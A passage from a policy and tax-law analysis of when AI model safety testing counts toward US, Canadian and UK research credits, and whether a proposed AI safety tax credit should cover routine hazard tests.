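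- If the company developed the software to sell or license, testing stops counting when the company has established that it is technologically feasible, has produced the master copy, and has it ready for sale or licensing.

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers could argue for either category. The section 41 regulation treats cloud-based business software as developed for sale, but only under the rules on internal software. If the same approach applies here, the later date governs a model meant for customers.

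No later guidance appears to have replaced the cut-off. The IRS modified the notice in 2024. Its main procedure under the 2025 tax act covers elections, amended returns and accounting methods, according to the IRS (2025). Software development costs still count as research expenditures under the new section 174A, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Understanding the OBBBA Research or Experimental Expenditure Procedures for Tax Professionals*. The cut-off therefore probably still applies, but the IRS wrote it for the old section 174 and described it as interim guidance.

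The notice does not add a third way to reach production. The IRS wrote that it did not intend to change the research credit rules, though it acknowledged that the notice affects which costs meet the credit's first requirement. Testing after the cut-off might still meet that requirement under the older, general definition of research costs if the company is trying to resolve uncertainty about the product. But the IRS rules out maintenance after release unless the maintenance produces an upgrade.

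### From checkpoint to update

| Stage | Ready for sale or use? | Meets basic requirements? | Where tests probably fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint during training | No | Seldom, though a late one may already beat the model on sale | Before production |
| Release candidate | Not if a failed test would send engineers back to work | Depends on whether safety is one of the requirements | Usually before production |
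| Use inside the company | Yes, if staff rely on it for ordinary work | Probably, at least for internal use | Disputed |
| Limited release | Yes for ordinary paying customers, but not necessarily for outside testers | Usually, for those customers | After production if customers are buying a finished service |
| General release | Yes | Yes | After production of that version |
| Update | The old version is, and the new one is not until engineers finish it | The same | Before production, if the update is a new component |

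A limited release does not necessarily end the research. Estech, the telephone company whose bug reports helped it win its case, had outside businesses try its products before commercial production. A developer could similarly give an unfinished model to a few dozen companies in return for reports of its failures. If it charged them the normal price for unrestricted use, its claim that the release was for research would be much less convincing.

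### A trained model awaiting clearance

Suppose the fifth model has finished training, writes good code, and would make money from its first day on sale. The developer's safety policy forbids releasing it until it passes the hazard tests. An examiner could argue that the model already meets the company's basic requirements and lacks only permission to be sold. The word "basic" supports this, because it implies that a component can reach production while the company still wants to improve it.

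The developer can reply that the regulation refers to the requirements "of the taxpayer" for the component's sale or use. If the developer will not sell a model unless its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, meeting that threshold is one of the developer's requirements for sale. It is also reasonable to call the requirement functional, since it concerns how the product responds to users. On this reading, the tests come before commercial production.

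The developer's reading has a weakness, because a company could delay production indefinitely by adding reviews to its policy. The United States Tax Court refused to let Union Carbide create uncertainty by ignoring what the company already knew, and a judge would probably be just as suspicious of a review that served no purpose.

A sensible way to decide whether a model is finished is to ask what would happen if it failed its evaluation. The model is not finished if the engineers do not know whether it will pass and would have to change it or its safeguards if it failed. If they already have good evidence that it meets the 99% standard and are waiting for a committee to sign the report, the model is probably finished. So is a model that the developer holds back only because it lacks servers or wants a better launch date.

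### Two companies that held models back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

Test results are better evidence of whether the model was finished than its planned release date. An examiner might cite that date, but it was only a forecast. When Amoco's treatment failed in Union Carbide's furnaces, Judge Goeke called the failure "a clear indication" that the treatment did not meet the company's needs. By the same reasoning, the tests that stopped the Astra release came before production, unless OpenAI was already relying on the model internally. OpenAI would still have to show that its engineers had an open question about the design when they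 started testing.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Research on the shelved model could qualify for the credit even if OpenAI never sells that model. If the failed tests helped engineers design GPT-6.2, OpenAI could also argue that the tests were part of GPT-6.2's development.

Anthropic's case is different because its stated reason for delaying release was its misuse filters. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters improved. If Anthropic named the model and its filters as a single business component, that component would not be ready for general sale. If it named them separately, an examiner could argue that the model was finished and only the filters were still in development. Tests of how well the filters stop attacks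 would then be safer to claim than tests of the model's knowledge of pathogens.

### Models that a company uses but does not sell

Internal use gives the examiner a stronger argument. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company could test such a model for months without ever preparing it for sale.

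A business component can be something that a company only uses itself, like the tyre maker's belts. The developer would therefore have a weak argument that "commercial" in "commercial sale or use" describes both "sale" and "use", and that helping its own engineers write code is not commercial use.

The developer has a better argument if its staff are only trying the model out. Estech's employees used new telephone systems in their own office before commercial production, and the company still won its case. The Treasury's rules on internal software also recognise that a company may use a product internally "for purposes of testing prior to commercial sale".

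Union Carbide's experience with its new catalyst, UCAT-J, suggests how to tell a trial from ordinary use. Goeke noted that the company was not yet licensing UCAT-J to others and had not made it the primary catalyst in its own plant. An AI developer could similarly show that its engineers still used the fourth model for most of their work and were recording the fifth model's mistakes. If they had replaced the fourth model with the fifth, the examiner would have good evidence that production had begun.

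A waiting period before internal use would make the date easier to prove. Amodei wrote that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Tests run during those 14 days would come before that use, although the company might already be using the model for other purposes.

A model can also be good enough for a company's own engineers but not for the public. Engineers may work under close monitoring, while the public includes people who want to make weapons. The developer could argue that the public version is a separate component with stricter requirements.

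The Treasury accepts a similar separation in an example about facilities software. A company uses the software internally for several years, then improves it for sale, and the Treasury treats the improvements as separate from the original software. The example concerns only the rules on internal software, so the developer could use it as an analogy but not as direct authority. It would also help more with the cost of building public safeguards than with the cost of testing an unchanged internal model.

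If the developer never intends to sell the model, the notice's earlier cut-off is likely to apply. Tests would stop counting as software development when the developer placed the model in service, even if later tests revealed new hazards.

### Research on a service that is already running

A developer can still do research after customers start using a model. Union Carbide's two projects that qualified as research both took place in plants that were making goods for sale. The IRS accepted that research in a working plant can qualify, but argued that the Amoco trial came after commercial production. The plant's process already met the company's requirements, and the trial did not interrupt production or spoil the product.

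Goeke agreed that the existing process was in commercial use, but he considered only the work of testing the treatment, which was not yet ready. In the UCAT-J project, he applied the exclusion only to the production process, which still had serious problems, not to the saleable plastic. He also rejected the IRS's description of the work as trial production runs, troubleshooting or debugging.

Suppose the developer tries a new filter on 5% of the fifth model's live traffic. The model is already in production, but the filter is unproven, so comparing the filtered traffic with the rest could qualify. Running this experiment would not by itself make the usual checks on the other 95% qualify.

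The comparison with Union Carbide is imperfect because the company's research concerned production processes, which the law treats as separate components. A filter is arguably part of the product that customers buy, so a developer may have a stronger case if it calls the filtered service an improved product.

### Costs the company would have paid anyway

Union Carbide gained almost nothing from winning on those two projects. It had claimed $56.2 million of additional research spending for 1994 and $145.4 million for 1995, across all 106 projects. Raw materials made up most of the cost of the projects that went to trial, and Goeke refused to count materials that the company would have bought anyway, which left only the $1,045 in wages.

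In 2012, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the United States Tax Court's decision. The company's lawyer had argued that the company should get credit for everything that went into the product, even though it would have made and sold that product without the research. The judges thought this would create "an unintended windfall". They held that the credit covers only the additional supplies that the research required.

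Judge Pooler agreed with the result but thought Congress "may well have intended" to give the larger credit. In her view, Congress had not written the law clearly enough to rule out the IRS's interpretation. In comments on the website of the law firm Miller & Chevalier, Patricia Sweeney noted that companies can still claim the incremental costs. But at least in the Second Circuit, they must prove they would not have incurred the production costs they claim without the research.

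AI developers spend more on computing than on raw materials. Roberson and colleagues list computer rental as a research expense separate from supplies, so the Second Circuit's ruling does not directly cover it. But the court relied on a regulation that excludes "indirect research expenditures" for supplies and for the use of personal property, which could include rented servers. The IRS would probably argue that the same limit applies to computer rental.

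Suppose the developer pays $40 million a month to rent servers for the fifth model. It runs the new filter on 5% of traffic for a month, and the filter increases the computing needed for that traffic by 20%. Serving those customers would have cost $2 million without the filter, which adds $400,000. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the developer could claim only the $400,000 of computing, plus its engineers' wages for the experiment. This limit would not affect a release candidate that the developer ran only for tests, because it would not have needed that computing without the tests.

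The developer might be able to claim more by relying on the poultry case. KPMG (2026) highlights the ruling that a company can count the full cost of raising a "pilot model", in that case the test chickens. The developer might call the filtered service a pilot model of an improved product and claim the whole $2.4 million. An examiner would reply that the developer was serving its customers as usual. The developer would then have to show that, like the poultry company, it was trying to improve its product and not just cut costs.

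Manufacturers are trying to overturn the rule on supplies. In April 2026, the National Association of Manufacturers (2026) and the American Chemistry Council filed a brief supporting J.G. Boswell, a company with a case before Judge Greaves, who also decided the poultry case. They argue that the statute covers "any amount" spent on supplies used in research, with no exception for supplies the company would have bought anyway. They also point out that the Second Circuit deferred to the IRS under doctrines that the Supreme Court has since overruled or narrowed.

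This is a serious challenge, because the Second Circuit admitted that the regulation did not clearly answer the question. But the judges also reasoned that Congress meant to encourage additional research, and that argument does not depend on deference to the IRS. The Tax Court does not appear to have ruled on the question.

A developer that rents its computers might not benefit if the National Association of Manufacturers wins. The association argues that Congress gave the Treasury no specific authority to define supplies, but Congress did authorize the Treasury to write rules about computer rental. The law also defines supplies as tangible property, so the developer could not easily call its rented computing a supply.

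### When an update starts the clock again

The exclusion applies separately to each business component, so testing can qualify again when a developer starts work on a new one. In the Treasury's example, a company that has sold a widget for several years begins a project to develop "a new or improved widget". The Treasury treats the result as a new component, and the earlier sales do not disqualify the research. Testing a sixth model, or an improved version of the fifth, can therefore qualify while the developer is still selling the fifth.

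The example does not specify how large the improvement has to be. Retraining the model to do something new or developing a substantially better filter should be enough. Adding one known attack to a list of blocked phrases looks more like debugging.

Changing a model for one customer may not create a new component either. In another of the Treasury's examples, a manufacturer sells a customer rail cars with fewer seats and better upholstery. Designing rail cars normally requires complex testing, but the manufacturer only adapted an existing design for this order. A developer that changes a model's tone for a bank and reruns its hazard tests would likewise only be adapting an existing model.

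Safety updates may also fall outside the definition of an upgrade in Notice 2023-63, which generally covers changes that let software perform new tasks or make it materially faster or more efficient. An update that makes a model refuse more requests may do neither, and an extra filter usually makes the service slower. Such an update could count as maintenance under a literal reading of the notice, in which case its cost after release would fail the credit's first requirement.

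That would be odd, because the research credit expressly covers improvements in reliability and quality. The developer could argue that a filter performs a new task when it detects attacks that the old one missed. It could also quote the IRS's statement that the notice was not meant to change the credit rules. These arguments are probably good enough for a major new safeguard but less convincing for a small patch.

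The developer also has to establish when the new project began. Suppose routine monitoring in June reveals a new kind of attack on the fifth model. In July, engineers start designing a filter to stop it and rerun the hazard tests on the existing model to get a baseline. The June monitoring relates to a model already in commercial production, but the July tests can count as research on the new filter, much as the poultry company could count the cost of feeding its usual breed for comparison.

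A developer that is always working on its next model could try to attribute every test of its current model to the development of the next. An examiner would then ask what the engineers planned to change in the next model and how each test was meant to help them decide on those changes.

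## How drug trials and foreign research credits treat testing

The Treasury's cut-off at commercial production has an exception for drug companies, which can claim the research credit for some clinical trials even after the drug is on sale. Congress has also given them a credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Canada and the United Kingdom have their own rules on which tests count as research.

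To compare these rules, suppose the developer has built two filters for its fifth model and has to choose between them. Its engineers run their existing evaluation suite on the model once with each filter. Under the US research credit, the runs are probably part of a process of experimentation if the engineers did not already know which filter would work.

### Trials of a drug that is already on sale

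Under the exception in the eCFR regulation, a company that already sells a drug abroad can still claim for clinical testing done before the drug's commercial production in the United States. A company can also claim for some trials after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug. The trial must aim to establish a new use, characteristic, indication, combination, dosage or delivery form, and the change must require FDA approval.

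For example, if a company sells an arthritis drug and tests whether it also treats lupus, the exception should cover the trial because the FDA would have to approve the new indication. If the company tests the approved dose on more arthritis patients to give its sales staff better figures, the exception does not apply. The lupus trial must still meet the other requirements for qualified research.

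AI developers have no such exception. Once a model is on sale in Canada, it is in commercial production, even if its US release is months away. A developer that tests a released chatbot for a new use, such as running laboratory equipment, has to show that it is developing a new or improved business component.

The developer does not need an exception to compare the two filters before release. After release, a rule copied from the drug exception would help only if a government agency had to approve the new filter.

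### A credit for the test itself

The orphan drug credit, in section 45C, applies to clinical testing whether or not the testing is also qualified research. The U.S. Code's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions* sets the credit at 25% of a company's qualified clinical testing expenses for the year, with no base amount to exceed.

Congress created the orphan drug credit in January 1983 to encourage research on diseases so rare that companies would otherwise have little financial reason to study them. The original rate was 50%, and the credit was due to expire at the end of 1987. Congress extended it several times, let it lapse from January 1995 to June 1996, and made it permanent in 1997. The 2017 tax act halved the rate.

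A Treasury regulation from 1988, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Credit for clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases* (2011), explains which tests count. It gives the old 50% rate, but section 45C sets the same limits on timing:

- The company tests the drug on people, under the FDA's rules for drugs it has not yet approved.
- The testing takes place after the FDA designates the drug as a treatment for a rare disease.
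- It takes place before the FDA approves the drug.

Under the regulation, the testing must also be necessary for approval, and its main purpose must be to obtain the data the company needs to sell the drug in the United States.

None of these conditions requires the company to evaluate alternatives. Congress borrowed the research credit's list of eligible expenses but replaced "qualified research" with "clinical testing". A trial that follows a standard procedure to confirm an expected result can therefore earn the credit. The company can also count 100% of what it pays outside testers, instead of 65%. Equipment remains ineligible, and so does testing that somebody else pays for. Testing abroad generally does not count either.

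Congress also had a fairly simple way to identify drugs that needed a subsidy. A disease is rare if it affects no more than 200,000 people in the United States. A more common disease can also qualify if the company has no reasonable expectation of recovering the drug's development cost from US sales. Congress would find it much harder to identify the AI hazards that companies have too little reason to test for.

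Under a similar credit for AI, comparing the two filters would qualify only if the developer needed the results to get its model approved. A regulator might want evidence that the developer had chosen the better filter, just as the FDA might want a trial comparing two doses. If the regulator wanted results only for the filter in the final product, the runs with the rejected filter might not count. The final check that the release candidate stops 99% of dangerous requests would be easier to claim, although it is one of the hardest to claim under the research credit.

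### When a test could earn both credits

When a drug trial qualifies for both the orphan drug credit and the research credit, the IRS tells companies they may choose the orphan drug credit for those expenses. Judge Toro (2023) explained in *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that this choice also affects the company's research credit in later years.

United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked on treatments for a rare childhood cancer and for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It claimed both credits from 2011 to 2014. It excluded its 2014 clinical testing expenses from that year's research spending, as the law requires. It also excluded earlier clinical testing expenses from the three-year average that sets the base for the simplified method, which cut the average from $49.3 million to $22.6 million and raised the 2014 research credit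 from $1.6 million to $2.8 million.

Section 45C expressly requires companies to include clinical testing expenses in "base period research expenses" if they also qualify as research. United Therapeutics argued that this requirement had lapsed in 1989, when Congress removed the definition of that phrase from the research credit. In the Tax Court, Judge Toro gave the phrase its ordinary meaning and ruled for the IRS. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed in June 2024. Judge Harris (2024), in *United Therapeutics Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, pointed out that the company's reading would have left half of the rule against double-counting with no effect.

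The same rule would matter for a safety credit. Suppose Congress offered a 25% credit for hazard tests on these terms, and a developer spent $400 million on qualified research every year, including $30 million on hazard tests. Under the simplified method:

| What the developer claims | Research credit | Credit for tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research credit only | 14% × (400 − 200) = $28.0 million | None | $28.0 million |
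| Both credits, if the tests are also research | 14% × (370 − 200) = $23.8 million | $7.5 million | $31.3 million |
| Both credits, if the tests are not research | 14% × (370 − 185) = $25.9 million | $7.5 million | $33.4 million |

If the tests also qualify as research, the new credit adds only $3.3 million, or 11% of their cost. If the new credit's rate were below 14%, the developer would do better to keep claiming the research credit for the tests.

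The developer would also gain $2.1 million by showing that its hazard tests were not research. It might then call them quality control while the IRS argued that they were experiments, much as Union Carbide and the IRS reversed their usual positions over the cold boxes.

### How far an AI test resembles a drug trial

The orphan drug credit works because the FDA decides when a company may sell a drug. *P.L. 75–717* (U.S. Congress, 1938), the main federal drug law, bars companies from selling a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved it. US law does not appear to require similar approval for AI models. Developers usually decide whether their own models have passed, under safety policies that they wrote and can change.

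A company running a drug trial also normally decides in advance which result, called the endpoint, will show whether the drug works. Some AI tests have a fixed endpoint too, such as the 99% threshold for stopping dangerous requests, but others, such as Anthropic's biology trial, apparently do not.

A drug's approval has an official date, so a company can easily tell which trials came before it. An AI developer chooses when to release a model, and may let its staff or a few customers use it before then. An approved drug also stays largely the same, while a developer can change a model's system prompt or filters every week.

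AI testing sometimes has a fixed endpoint, but it has no regulator or approval date comparable to those for drugs. A developer could therefore claim more of a credit for testing "necessary for approval" by adding tests to its own policy. Canada and the United Kingdom avoid this problem because their general research credits depend on what the company was trying to find out, not on a regulator's approval.

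### Canada: the reason for the test

Canada's credit for scientific research and experimental development has a basic rate of 15%. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Guidelines on the eligibility of work for scientific research and experimental development* (2021), the definition of such work excludes "quality control or routine testing of materials, devices, products or processes" but includes testing that is "commensurate with the needs, and directly in support" of research or experimental development in Canada.

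The agency distinguishes the two by asking why the company did the work. In its example, a company collects data for quality control, and its researchers later find the data useful. The company cannot claim the cost because it collected the data for its normal business. It can claim the cost of collecting data specifically for an experiment. This test is close to the most sensible reading of "routine" in the US exclusions.

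The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED Glossary* (2026) describes routine testing as testing in the course of normal business operations, such as tests of whether users will accept a product and how it compares with its competitors. By this description, a developer that runs a coding benchmark to use the score in marketing is doing routine testing.

The agency's glossary describes quality control more broadly than the US definition does, because it covers conformity to design specifications and is not limited to particular units of a product. A Canadian examiner would therefore find it easier to classify the 99% test as quality control. However, the glossary is only a plain-language guide and does not replace the law.

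Running the existing evaluation suite to compare the two filters would count toward the credit if it supported experimental development. For that, the developer must have been unable to learn from its own staff or public sources whether either filter would achieve the result it wanted, and it must have run the suite to find out. If it runs the suite on every model anyway and its engineers merely consult the scores, the agency could treat the expense as a routine testing cost.

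The amount of testing also matters. If 40 runs are enough to compare the filters and the developer does 200, the extra 160 are not "commensurate with the needs" of the experiment.

Canada is stricter than the United States about what the company must be trying to learn. Its tax agency looks for conceptual knowledge, such as a theory or a predictive model, and not just data or measurements. Finding that one filter stops 99.2% of dangerous requests and another stops 97% is a measurement, while explaining why the better filter catches requests spread over several messages is closer to conceptual knowledge. The test runs don't have to produce that explanation by themselves, but they must support work that aims at one.

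This requirement goes back at least to 1986, when Canada's finance department confirmed that development must embody some scientific or technological advancement. The Canada Revenue Agency's *A brief history of the guidance on the eligibility of work* describes the exchange, which was about keeping routine development out of the credit.

In Canada, experimental development can take place during commercial production, although the costs a company may claim depend on the circumstances of the production run. A developer trying a filter on 5% of its live traffic might therefore have a claim, but it would have to separate the experiment from its ordinary service.

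### The United Kingdom: when the uncertainty ends

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, applies government guidelines that it reproduces in *CIRD81910* (2023). The UK Government's *Research and Development (Prescribed Activities) Regulations 2023* give these guidelines legal force.

To qualify for the research credit, a British company must seek an advance in the overall knowledge or capability of a scientific or technological field. Learning something new only to the company is not enough, though it can be in the United States. The work must also address an uncertainty that a competent professional could not readily resolve. It can still qualify if a rival has already solved the problem but kept the answer secret, which could matter to AI developers that publish little about their safeguards.

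Once a project meets this standard, its testing methods can be ordinary. In one example in the guidelines, a company searches for new drug molecules with a routine computer program. In another, a company develops a weedkiller and uses established methods to test how well it works and whether it is toxic to people and wildlife. Both count as research because the tests help resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty.

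In a third example, which closely resembles the choice of filter, a company compares two possible designs for controlling part of a new manufacturing process. The comparison counts because it helps resolve the uncertainty in the process. Running the existing evaluation suite with each filter should count for the same reason, unless a competent professional could readily have worked out the answer. HMRC's *CIRD81960* confirms that the same approach applies to software. The runs would not count if both filters were standard products and published results already showed which was better.

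The British guidelines are unusually clear about when testing stops being research. A company can count tests of a prototype as research until it has made the necessary changes and retested them satisfactorily, at which point the uncertainty is gone.

HMRC's *How to identify qualifying R&D activities (part 4)* applies this rule to a company whose engine oil additive is not performing as expected. The engineers schedule 20 days of trials in the factory and find a solution on day 12. Only those first 12 days qualify, because the engineers spend the other eight fine-tuning the process and testing it against manufacturing standards.

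Suppose the developer likewise plans 20 rounds of tests on its two filters, and round 12 settles which one works. If the engineers spend the remaining eight rounds making small adjustments, the developer should leave those rounds out of its claim, because Britain has no equivalent of the US 80% rule that would let it include them. British companies can claim for some activities that support research indirectly, but only those on a fixed list.

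HMRC also excludes testing to obtain regulatory certification for a product the company has already shown to work. This rule is nearly the opposite of the one for the orphan drug credit, which requires that the testing be necessary for approval. A final hazard test that the developer's engineers fully expect to pass would probably not qualify in Britain, even if a regulator required it.

A failed safety test can still lead to research. In an HMRC example, a company builds a caravan from existing technology and finds that standard fireproofing will not satisfy tough new rules. No suitable alternative exists, so the company starts a project to develop one. It can claim for that project, but not for building the original caravan or for the work that revealed the problem. By the same reasoning, a developer whose release candidate stopped only 97% of dangerous requests could claim for developing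 a new kind of filter, but perhaps not for the test that exposed the weakness.

HMRC also separates an experiment from the business around it. In another example, a sports team fits monitoring devices to its players to study their recovery. The team can claim the cost of fitting the devices and organising the data, but not the cost of the training session. Similarly, a developer that compared its filters on live traffic could claim for the comparison but not for serving its customers.

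### The Frascati Manual: prototypes and trial phases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the Frascati Manual to help government statisticians measure research spending consistently. The manual does not grant tax credits, but many countries have drawn on its definitions. Under the 2015 edition, work counts as research if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

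Statisticians who follow the manual leave out routine tests, even when research staff perform them. They include the design, construction and testing of prototypes if the main aim is further improvement, and trial production if it involves full-scale testing that leads to more design and engineering work.

Under these rules, the comparison of the two filters should count if the filters are new enough, because the engineers are still improving the product and will use the result to decide its design. Running the same suite again after they have chosen a filter, only to confirm that the finished product still works, is routine testing.

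The manual uses a simpler convention for drugs, which companies test in three standard phases before approval and sometimes in a fourth afterwards. Statisticians can count the first three phases as research, and the fourth only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. They therefore do not have to decide whether each trial before approval was an experiment, even though a phase 3 trial may largely confirm what earlier trials suggested.

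This convention depends on phases that drug companies and regulators already recognise. An AI developer could cite it as a reason to count every pre-release hazard test as research. But AI developers have no agreed phases, so a company could call almost any pre-release check its phase 3 trial.

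## Why routine testing is excluded and whether the reason applies to safety

The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom all exclude routine testing from their research credits. Legislators drafting a safety credit might copy that exclusion out of habit, and a developer could then claim little for rerunning its hazard tests on a new model. Whether they should copy it depends on why the exclusion exists.

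*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for AI safety. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel in the SMU Law Review, proposes a credit for AI safety research.

### The reasons Congress gave

The Senate Finance Committee (1981) explained why it wanted a research credit but gave no separate reason for excluding quality control testing. It borrowed section 174's definition of research, and the regulation under that section already excluded such testing, along with efficiency surveys, advertising and promotions. The committee itself excluded research done abroad, research in the social sciences and humanities, and government-funded research. The final act also used the section 174 definition, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery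 Tax Act of 1981* (1981).

The reason therefore has to be inferred from the committee's case for the credit. Business spending on research had fallen from 2.01% of national output in 1968 to 1.58% in 1975, and had stayed near that level. The committee thought that companies were reluctant to spend scarce money on "uncertain rewards", and that the decline had hurt productivity and American competitiveness. Little of this applies to inspection, because a company that checks its paint nozzles knows roughly what it will get for the money.

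In 1986, Congress narrowed the credit's definition of research. It required a process of experimentation and wrote into the statute the exclusions for routine testing and for work after commercial production. The House tax committee had complained that some companies were claiming the credit for virtually any cost of developing a product, so the exclusions also help stop companies from relabelling ordinary expenses as research.

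### Who benefits from research and from inspection

Economists give a fuller reason, which is that research produces knowledge other companies can use without paying for it, so the company that did the work receives only part of the benefit. The Congressional Research Service reports that the return to society is typically two to four times the return to the company. It estimates that the credit's effective rate would have to rise from 8.2% to 14% to correct for a return twice as large, and to 21% for one four times as large.

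Inspection seldom produces knowledge of that kind. If a manufacturer finds a cracked weld, its customers get a better product, but its rivals learn nothing from the discovery. The manufacturer can recover the cost through its prices and reputation, so a subsidy would mostly pay for work it would have done anyway.

That reasoning assumes that a faulty product mainly hurts the people who buy it. It is less convincing for an AI model that could help one user poison thousands of strangers.

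### The argument for paying for a repeated test

The case for treating a safety credit differently has four premises:

1. A safety credit aims to reduce harm to people other than the developer and its customers.
2. A repeated test can prevent such harm without producing any knowledge that others could use.
3. The developer receives only part of that benefit, so it will test less than the public would want.
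4. Congress left routine testing out of the research credit because such testing does little for outsiders.

If all four are true, the reason for excluding routine testing does not apply to a safety credit, and legislators would need a new reason to exclude such testing from it.

Both proposals support the first premise. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the advocacy group's plan, Haykel argues that safety research benefits the public but may not make the developer any money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel similarly write that AI companies capture the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the gravest dangers.

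To illustrate the second premise, suppose ten versions of a model have passed the developer's biology tests, and before the eleventh an engineer accidentally weakens a filter. The tests reveal the mistake and the engineer restores the filter. Nobody has learned anything about how to build filters, but a dangerous request that would have succeeded now fails. Testing before release usually aims to prevent such failures. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* describes this testing as an attempt to reduce the risks of making a powerful model public.

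Whether the third premise holds depends on the hazard. A developer whose chatbot insults customers will lose many of them, so it already has good reason to test for that. It would bear a much smaller share of the damage from an epidemic its chatbot helped cause. Competition may make the problem worse. The Harris School of Public Policy describes an economic model of companies racing to build highly capable AI, in which a company cannot spend on safety what it spends on speed. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also say that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. But this ratio doesn't show that companies do too little routine testing, since rerunning a test may be cheap.

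The fourth premise is incomplete because it leaves out the concern about relabelling. That concern applies at least as strongly to a safety credit, since almost any test of an AI model has some bearing on safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016) reports complaints that the ambiguous definition of research causes disputes with the IRS. Paying for every safety test would end arguments about which tests are routine, but companies and examiners would then argue about which tests concern safety.

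### Whether developers would run the tests anyway

Even if routine tests prevent harm, a credit achieves nothing when the developer would have run them without it. Suppose that rerunning one hazard test costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $500 million of damage to outsiders. The test is worth $5 million to them on average. A 25% credit cuts the developer's cost to $750,000, and its effect depends on how much the developer itself would lose from the fault:

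| Developer's own loss from the fault | Value of the test to the developer | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | Skips the test | Still skips it |
| $90 million | $0.9 million | Skips the test | Runs it |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | Runs the test | Runs it and collects $250,000 |

The credit changes the decision only for tests in the middle row. Nobody seems to know how many hazard tests belong there. The closest evidence comes from the research credit.

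The Congressional Research Service estimates that the research credit reduces the annual cost of an investment in research by 8.6%. In older studies, each 1% fall in cost raised research spending by about 1%, while recent studies have found increases of 2% to 4%. The credit would therefore raise research spending by between 8.6% and 34.3%. At an effective rate of 8.2%, each dollar of credit would produce roughly $1 to $3 of extra research.

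If spending on hazard testing responded in the same way, a 25% credit would raise the developer's spending from $30 million to between $37.5 million and $60 million, of which the Treasury would pay $9.4 million to $15 million. If the developer's spending didn't change, the Treasury would pay $7.5 million for tests the developer would have run anyway.

A tax credit probably increases routine testing less than it increases research. A research team can usually find another project to spend money on, but a developer that has run its evaluation suite properly on a release candidate gains little by running it again. Several developers have also promised in their safety policies to run such tests. Extra money might do more for red-teaming, where a longer search can find faults that a shorter one misses.

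Sometimes the developer is short of time rather than money. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its 2024 model GPT-4o to keep its lead over competitors. A credit would have made those evaluations cheaper, but it would not have compensated OpenAI for launching late.

Legislators could try to pay only for tests that a developer would not otherwise have run. Congress attempted something similar by limiting the research credit to spending above a base amount, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit would be.

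Paying for tests that would have happened anyway might even make AI less safe. Jensen (2023) modelled competing AI developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and found that subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can often be harmful. The paper is about the price of computing, so its result does not directly apply to a credit for tests. But a developer that receives $7.5 million for its existing tests can spend the money on training a more powerful model.

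### Tests that nobody acts on

A test prevents harm only if someone responds to the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation also reports that OpenAI analysed GPT-4o again after releasing it to the public and found that it exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. By contrast, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. A credit based on spending would pay the same rate for both sets of tests.

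Whether a company acts on its results matters less for a research credit than for one meant to prevent harm. Another company may still learn from and use research that the first one ignores, but a failed hazard test that the developer ignores has probably helped nobody. Legislators who want to prevent harm therefore have a reason to ask what the developer did with its results, even if they do not care whether it learned anything new.

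One way to do this is to attach conditions to the money. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of Jensen's paper, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone. But developers would then want the audit to be easy, and they would have less reason to search for faults that might cost them the discount.

### Requiring the tests instead

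Cars raise a similar problem, because brake tests protect pedestrians who didn't buy the car. Governments handle this mainly through safety standards and lawsuits, and they could do the same for AI. A legal requirement to run hazard tests would cost the Treasury little beyond enforcement. It would also apply to the developer in the first row of the table, who would skip the test even with a 25% credit.

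Liability would increase the developer's own loss from a fault. In the same example, the developer would run the test without the credit once it expected to lose more than $100 million. Liability is weaker against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Arbel (2026) gives a political answer in the April essay *Catalytic Regulation*. Washington has little interest in imposing mandates on AI companies, but senators can support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies. Arbel also thinks that incentives could prepare the way for regulation by paying for better safety practices, which legislators might later require and courts might treat as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases.

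This answer suits research better than routine testing. Arbel admits that "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". If legislators don't know which tests to require, they have a good reason to subsidise the invention of better ones. A test becomes much easier to require once developers can run it the same way every time and know that it works. If Congress still refuses to require it, the realistic choice is between a credit and nothing, and a credit that prompts only a few extra tests may be worth having.

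### The 25% credit

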